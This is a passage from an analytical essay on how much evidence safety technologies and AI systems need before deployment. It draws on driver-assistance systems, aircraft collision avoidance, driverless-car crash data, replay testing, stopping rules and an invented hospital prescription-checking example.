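Lane departure systems show most clearly why technologies shouldn't be ranked by the number of past crashes they are relevant to. In the same count that gave 2.3 million crashes for forward collision systems, lane departure systems were relevant to as many as 10,000 fatal crashes a year, more than any of the other four technologies. Yet PARTS found no significant reduction in single-vehicle road-departure crashes for cars that only warned the driver. Cars that also steered back towards the lane had about 5% fewer. A warning cannot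 help a driver who is unconscious, and drivers can ignore it or turn it off.

UDV considers its results on lane-keeping consistent with an earlier forecast that these systems could prevent up to 4% of accidents. Two types of accident made up a smaller share of all accidents in cars with lane-keeping than in cars without it, by about 3 percentage points. But the cars with lane-keeping had only 16 accidents, so a single accident more or less would have changed their share by about 6 points, and the data could not have contradicted the forecast.

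### Aircraft collision avoidance

Airliners carry a system that tracks nearby aircraft and, if two are about to collide, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The United States began requiring it after an airliner and a small plane collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986. Simulations based on recorded air traffic suggest that it cuts the risk of a mid-air collision several-fold if pilots follow its instructions.

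On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo plane were heading towards each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss air traffic controller, working alone at two screens, noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the Russian plane's collision avoidance system told them to climb, and the cargo plane's system told its crew to descend. The cargo crew followed their system and the Russian crew followed the controller, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

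The failure at Überlingen was impossible before crews had automatic instructions that could conflict with the controller's, but it had already occurred in use. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines planes narrowly missed each other over Japan after one crew followed a controller against the system, and about 100 people were hurt. After Überlingen, the international rules made clear that pilots should follow the system. Engineers also improved how the software reverses its instructions when one crew does not comply.

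The system also has limits that a list of past collisions would not show. In January 2025 an airliner and a US Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport outside Washington, killing 67 people. The airliner's crew received an alert about nearby traffic but no instruction to climb or descend, because the system does not issue such instructions so close to the ground.

### What the better forecasts had in common

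| Technology | Expected benefit | Later result | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive train control | Could have prevented over 150 US accidents in 50 years | Effect hard to isolate; crossing deaths unaffected | Most rail deaths have other causes |
| Anti-lock brakes | 10–15% fewer serious crashes in Germany | In the US, 6–8% fewer crashes but about as many fatal ones | More cars ran off the road |
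| Electronic stability control | US mandate followed measurements | 20–23% fewer fatal crashes | No earlier forecast compared |
| Automatic emergency braking | Relevant to 1.2–2.3 million US crashes a year | 49% fewer collisions with the vehicle ahead | Relevant crashes are not all preventable |
| Lane departure warning alone | Relevant to up to 10,000 fatal US crashes a year | No significant reduction in road-departure crashes | Drivers have to respond |
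| Aircraft collision avoidance | Several-fold lower collision risk in simulations | Collisions are rare, but 71 people died at Überlingen | Crews can receive conflicting instructions |

Past accidents seem to be a better guide to how well a safety system will work when it acts through a narrow physical mechanism, needs no human response and gives people little reason to behave differently. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) and positive train control (PTC) come close to meeting all three conditions. AEB, for example, brakes when something is in the way, and most drivers rarely experience it. Lane departure warning and computer-aided mammography don't meet the second condition, because a person has to respond to what the system flags. Antilock brakes (ABS) have a simple mechanism, but they depend on how the driver brakes and steers, and they may have changed how some people drove.

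The conditions are not strict requirements. Collision avoidance in aircraft depends on pilots, but they train for it and the instruction is simple. Waymo's software is not a narrow mechanism, since it has to handle almost everything a driver does, yet its forecast held up. An AI code reviewer such as the one Datadog tested fails the first two conditions, because it has to recognise many kinds of mistake and engineers have to act on its comments. Its replay result should therefore be discounted more than a similar result for a brake.

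These cases cannot show how large that discount should be. They involve well-known technologies whose effects were measured, and Überlingen is famous because the outcome was so bad. A device that looked useless against past accidents may never have reached the market, so nobody knows whether that forecast was wrong. The average of the errors in the table would therefore be a poor guide to the error in the next forecast. The three conditions also come from results that were already known, which makes them vulnerable to hindsight bias. A fairer test would be to use them to write down a prediction for a new system before its results come in.

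## What evidence should be required before deployment

The evidence to require depends on the decision. A replay of 50 old outages is enough to justify another month's work on an AI code reviewer, but far too little to let it approve code changes by itself. The table lists kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest, except that monitoring comes last because it can only begin once a system is in use.

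| Evidence | What it can usually justify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching causes of incidents to AI functions | Building a prototype | Whether any real system can do the job |
| Replay on past incidents | More testing | False alarms, and whether people would act on the output |
| Replay with matched ordinary cases and blinded judges | Silent running | How often the system flags cases in daily use |
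| Silent running on live cases | A small deployment | How people respond to the system |
| Limited deployment with stopping rules | Gradual expansion | Whether something else explains the results |
| Randomised or well-controlled comparison | General use in similar conditions | Rare failures, later versions, other places |
| Monitoring afterwards | Continued use | Failures that have not happened yet |

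Silent running means operating a system on live cases without letting its output affect them, so that researchers can compare its decisions with what happened. A hospital could run a diagnostic model on every patient for three months, hide the results from doctors, and count how many patients it flags. But if the model flags a woman whose doctors see nothing wrong, nobody orders a scan, and it may take years to find out who was right. Silent running is also less useful for driving, because software can plan moves while a person drives, but once its plan differs from what the person does, other road users are reacting to the person.

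Crash rates become available too late to justify a first deployment. Waymo describes its published crash comparison as "retrospective validation" and says it judges readiness by a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The engineer Steven Shladover wants regulators to review and approve such cases before deployment. He wants each case to include figures from supervised driving that show how the company has reduced each foreseeable hazard.

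The evidence should also come from the system being deployed. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* put Waymo's early crash rate in San Francisco below the human benchmark and Cruise's well above it. A regulator who approved all driverless cars because of Waymo's results would have approved Cruise's too.

Monitoring is the weakest part of the American system. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the data were not good enough "to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". According to Axios, researchers want the reports to use the same injury scales as other federal crash databases, so that they don't have to judge each crash by its written description.

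### Rules for a fair replay

Replays are cheap, so developers will keep running them. They would be much more believable if developers followed these rules.

1. Use only incidents that happened after the system's training data ends, and remove anything from the files that people added later.
2. Test one fixed version of the system, with fixed settings, and run each case several times if the output varies.
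3. Write down in advance which incidents to include, what counts as a success and how many false alarms are acceptable.
4. Report every result, including failures, excluded cases and earlier attempts.

Leaving out earlier attempts can badly distort a result. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a code reviewer on the same 50 incidents, and each version has a 22% chance of catching each incident. The average version catches 11. If their results are independent, the luckiest version will typically catch 16 or 17 (about 33%). If the company published only that result, it would overstate its tool's ability by half, even though the reported figures were accurate. It can avoid this by choosing a version on one set of incidents and testing it on another.

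The result can depend heavily on how success is defined. In the Norwegian replay of interval cancers, the software scored 78% by one definition and 21% by a stricter one. A developer who has seen both figures will be tempted to choose the looser definition.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

In a limited deployment, the system acts on real cases, so somebody has to decide beforehand when to stop it. Suppose people would have 10 incidents on average during the trial, and the rule is to stop if the system reaches 17. A system exactly as safe as people would reach 17 by bad luck about 3% of the time. One twice as dangerous would reach it 78% of the time, so roughly one in five would pass. A longer trial would catch more of them but expose more people to the system.

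Counting incidents is also a slow way to notice a serious fault, so the rule should list failures that stop the trial immediately. Koopman asks what should make a company stand down when its cars keep breaking a traffic law. He points out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars in Austin, or used bus-tracking apps to avoid school buses. He also suggests that states consider something like the penalty points through which human drivers can lose their licences.

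Both sides of the debate about driverless cars appeal to drug trials. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin, who notes that researchers end a trial early if a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. Schneier also quotes a critic who thinks a drug trial with as many deaths as driverless cars have caused "would surely have been halted". The critic's comparison is misleading because people die in many drug trials, and what matters is whether more die with the drug than without it. Slotkin's comparison also has a weakness, because researchers write a trial's stopping rules before it starts and patients agree to take part, whereas pedestrians crossing in front of a Waymo have not agreed to take part.

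### The case for deploying early

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND built a model to estimate how many people would die on American roads depending on how soon driverless cars arrived. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their 500 scenarios.

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
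| Cars drive 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. The full report, *The Enemy of Good*, found that waiting until cars were 75% or 90% safer did not save lives in the long term under any of the conditions it examined, and in the worst case led to more than half a million additional deaths.

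The first cars would save almost none of those lives. If cars that are 10% safer drove 1% of American miles, they would prevent about 0.1% of deaths, or 37 a year at the 2016 toll. The early scenario does so much better because the cars spread and improve for 20 more years. Both the spread and the improvement are assumptions put into the model. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, say that the model does not predict how fast people will adopt the cars or how fast the cars will improve.

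*The Enemy of Good* says that waiting might cause no additional deaths if the cars improved rapidly without widespread deployment, which the researchers considered implausible. Something close to that has since happened. Waymo reached an 82% reduction in injury crashes with fewer than 5,000 cars, which had driven about 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year. Its cars are taxis in selected cities, so this does not show that a company could perfect a car for every road this way. It also does not support keeping cars off the road until they are nearly perfect, since Waymo learned partly by driving in public. But it suggests that a fairly small deployment can provide much of the learning that, in the paper's model, comes from a large one.

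Kalra did not advocate selling the cars as soon as they beat the average driver. She told RAND that the right answer was "probably somewhere in between", because a backlash after one bad crash could stop the whole industry. RAND disclosed that her spouse ran a robotics company developing autonomous vehicles, and said this had no influence on the research.

Slotkin makes the current case for early deployment. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) describes an open letter he organised with the cardiologist Eric Topol. The letter urges governments to allow deployment where the data support it and to make all companies report standardised safety data. The second demand matters because the letter's main evidence is a study by Waymo's own employees, and no other company publishes comparable figures.

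### The case for asking for more

Missy Cummings, an engineer and adviser to NHTSA, is among the driverless car industry's best-known critics. Yet she told Martin (2018), in *When Will Autonomous Vehicles be Safe Enough?*, that she would accept "a reliable 10% improvement over humans", the same threshold as in RAND's early scenario. She disagrees with enthusiasts about whether anyone can show that a car has reached it. She argues that removing the driver does not remove human error, because people write the software. She suggests testing driverless cars in stages, much as some places license teenage drivers.

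Proving a 10% reduction in deaths is nearly impossible. If a company's cars killed 10% fewer people per mile than human drivers, it would need about 25 billion miles to have an even chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that they killed fewer at all. That is over 90 times as far as Waymo has driven. Injury crashes are far more common, so the same calculation for them gives about 72 million miles, using Waymo's benchmark rate for human drivers. A regulator could therefore reasonably require proof of fewer injury crashes before a large expansion, but requiring proof of a small reduction in deaths would amount to a ban.

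Cummings's estimates show how quickly the evidence can change. Autoblog's *Elon Musk's worst nightmare* (2023) reports her finding that robotaxis were four to eight times as likely to crash as human-driven cars. She later told the podcast host Ian Krietzberg that Waymo was on par with Uber and Lyft drivers, who by her analysis crash four to six times as often as the average driver. She also said a fair statistical comparison would need about 250 million miles. Waymo has now driven more than that, and both its own analysis and IIHS's favour its cars by a wide margin. Her doubts about highways remain unresolved because Waymo has suspended freeway trips.

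Koopman's main objection in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* would apply even if driverless cars were proven safer on average. He imagines that they cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that all 10,000 victims are children hit in school crosswalks by cars running red lights. He also imagines cars that never kill their passengers but triple pedestrian deaths to about 22,600, so total deaths would still fall by more than 40%. In both cases, the average would hide a large new risk to people who gain little from the cars.

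He therefore proposes several thresholds that a car must meet separately. It should cause no more harm overall than comparable human-driven cars, put no identifiable group at substantially greater risk, obey traffic laws unless there is a good reason not to, and avoid crashes as well as a competent professional driver would. He does not ask for perfection and sees no reason to hold back a car that meets every threshold.

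A reader of Koopman's blog replied that it may be worth accepting cars that are worse in a few rare situations if they save many lives overall. In Koopman's extreme example, banning the cars would lead to 30,000 more deaths a year, which seems fairer only to the children. Koopman accepts that meeting his thresholds might mean saving somewhat fewer lives at first.

In practice, there is usually an option between a ban and unlimited use. A company can shrink its system's operating domain, the places and conditions in which the system is designed to work. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, which would have reduced its service only on school days in one city. Enforcing Koopman's thresholds this way gives up far less than a ban would, and RAND's numbers are not a reason to reject it. Waymo's cars have had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians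 and 82% fewer with motorcyclists, so its record does not show the general shift of risk that Koopman imagines. But those averages are too broad to reveal a higher risk to children at bus stops.

Both sides can also overlook alternatives. *Selling AI* (Bailey and Erickson, 2019) argues that claims about lives saved draw attention away from other ways to make roads safer. RAND's two scenarios compare introducing driverless cars early with introducing them later, but a city deciding how to spend its money would also want to compare them with safer junctions or more buses.

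### Why one harm can outweigh several benefits

Decision makers may reject a system that helps people on average because they expect to be blamed for its mistakes. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) uses an invented example of AI in cancer diagnosis to show how this can happen.

In one example, 200 of every 1,000 patients have cancer. The AI leads clinicians to find 25 cancers they would have missed and to miss 10 they would have found. A missed cancer usually prompts a review, so reviewers trace 80% of the misses caused by the AI back to it. Reviewers rarely check correct diagnoses, so they trace only 1% of the extra finds to the AI. For every 1,000 patients, the clinic learns of eight cancers missed because of the AI and, on average, 0.25 found because of it.

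Lehner and Yeo score the diagnoses at 0.18 per patient without AI and 0.40 with it. But after they subtract the expected cost of blame, such as lawsuits, the clinic's own score with AI is 0.15, so it does better by refusing the AI. This result is sensitive to the numbers. The clinic would gain from using the AI if the penalty for a traced miss were 26 instead of 30, or if reviewers traced 24% of the finds. A hospital could approach that rate by auditing a random sample of correct diagnoses.

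Hindsight bias can widen the gap, because experts who review an AI's error may wrongly believe they would never have made it. Lehner and Yeo suggest changing how people use the system. A clinic could accept the AI's confident findings of cancer but ignore its confident all-clears, so that the AI never causes a miss. Another option is to keep the old method running alongside the new one. If a parole board sees recommendations from an old algorithm and its replacement, the public can learn about crimes the new one would have prevented as well as those it failed to predict.

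Their opening example is less convincing. Cruise's taxis were withdrawn after one dragged a pedestrian, and they present this as a freak accident overriding a large net benefit. But their evidence of the benefit is a comparison published by Cruise, and *Initial Indications* found that Cruise's taxis crashed more often than human drivers. Cruise also left the dragging out of a report to NHTSA, which is a good reason to distrust the company whatever its crash rate.

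Harm caused by AI should count the same as harm caused by a person, since a patient whose cancer goes undetected is no better off because a person made the mistake. But an AI's mistake can be stronger evidence of future harm, because every copy of the software may repeat it. A decision maker should therefore raise the estimate of new failures after such a mistake, and lower it again if engineers find the cause and show that they have fixed it. Fear of a lawsuit matters to the clinic, but it does not justify a regulator keeping the system from patients.

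### One decision in numbers

The following numbers are invented. A group of 20 hospitals of equal size handles a million prescriptions a year. Pharmacists check them all, but 200 patients a year still suffer serious harm from a wrong drug or dose. A company offers software to replace the pharmacists' check. In a replay of the 200 errors, the software would have stopped 120.

The managers ask for a fair replay on newer cases, and the figure falls to 90. Silent running shows that the software would delay 20,000 harmless prescriptions a year. If one in 2,000 of those delays seriously harms someone, false alarms would seriously harm 10 patients a year. The pharmacists stop 1,000 prescriptions a year that would have caused serious harm, and the software would let 40 of those through.

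| | Patients per year |
|---|---|
| Harm prevented, by the fair replay | 90 |
| Harm from false alarms | −10 |
| Harm from lost rescues | −40 |
| Net benefit before new failures | 40 |

The company's figure of 120 has fallen to 40, so new failures would have to harm more than 40 patients a year, or one for every 25,000 prescriptions, to reverse the choice. By the rule of three, 75,000 prescriptions without a new failure would rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. The hospitals handle that many in about four weeks, though somebody would have to check the software's decision on each one.

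Errors that pharmacists now catch but the software would miss matter just as much. The software catches 96% of the errors that pharmacists now catch. If it caught 92%, it would miss 80 of them, and the entire benefit would disappear even if the software caused no new failures.

### Reversibility and the worst case

Four weeks without a failure is almost no evidence about rare disasters. Suppose the software otherwise prevents harm to 40 patients a year, but each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update makes it approve dangerous doses everywhere, harming 5,000 patients before anyone stops it. That risk adds an average of 50 harmed patients a year, which is enough to make deployment the worse choice. If staff could notice the problem and switch the software off after 500 patients were harmed, the average would fall to 5, and the software would still prevent harm to a net 35 patients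 a year.

A reliable way to switch back from an AI system can be worth more than months of extra testing, but it has to stay reliable. If hospitals use software to check prescriptions and dismiss their pharmacists after a year, they can still turn the software off, but nobody will be there to take over the checks.

Starting in one hospital would limit the same disaster to about 250 patients. But if the software turned out to have no new failures, the other 19 hospitals would have missed the chance to protect 38 patients that year. A short pilot makes sense here because it would prevent most of the worst-case harm while giving up only a small part of the benefit, but a ten-year pilot would be much harder to defend.

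An AI code reviewer that only writes comments needs far less evidence. At worst, it mostly wastes time and earns some misplaced trust, and managers can turn it off in a minute, so a fair replay of past incidents and a random sample of harmless changes would justify trying it. A system that could launch nuclear missiles without human approval is at the other extreme, because nobody could undo its first mistake. Even if it ran for 40 years disconnected from the missiles and never gave a false launch order, that record would be consistent with one false order every 13 years.
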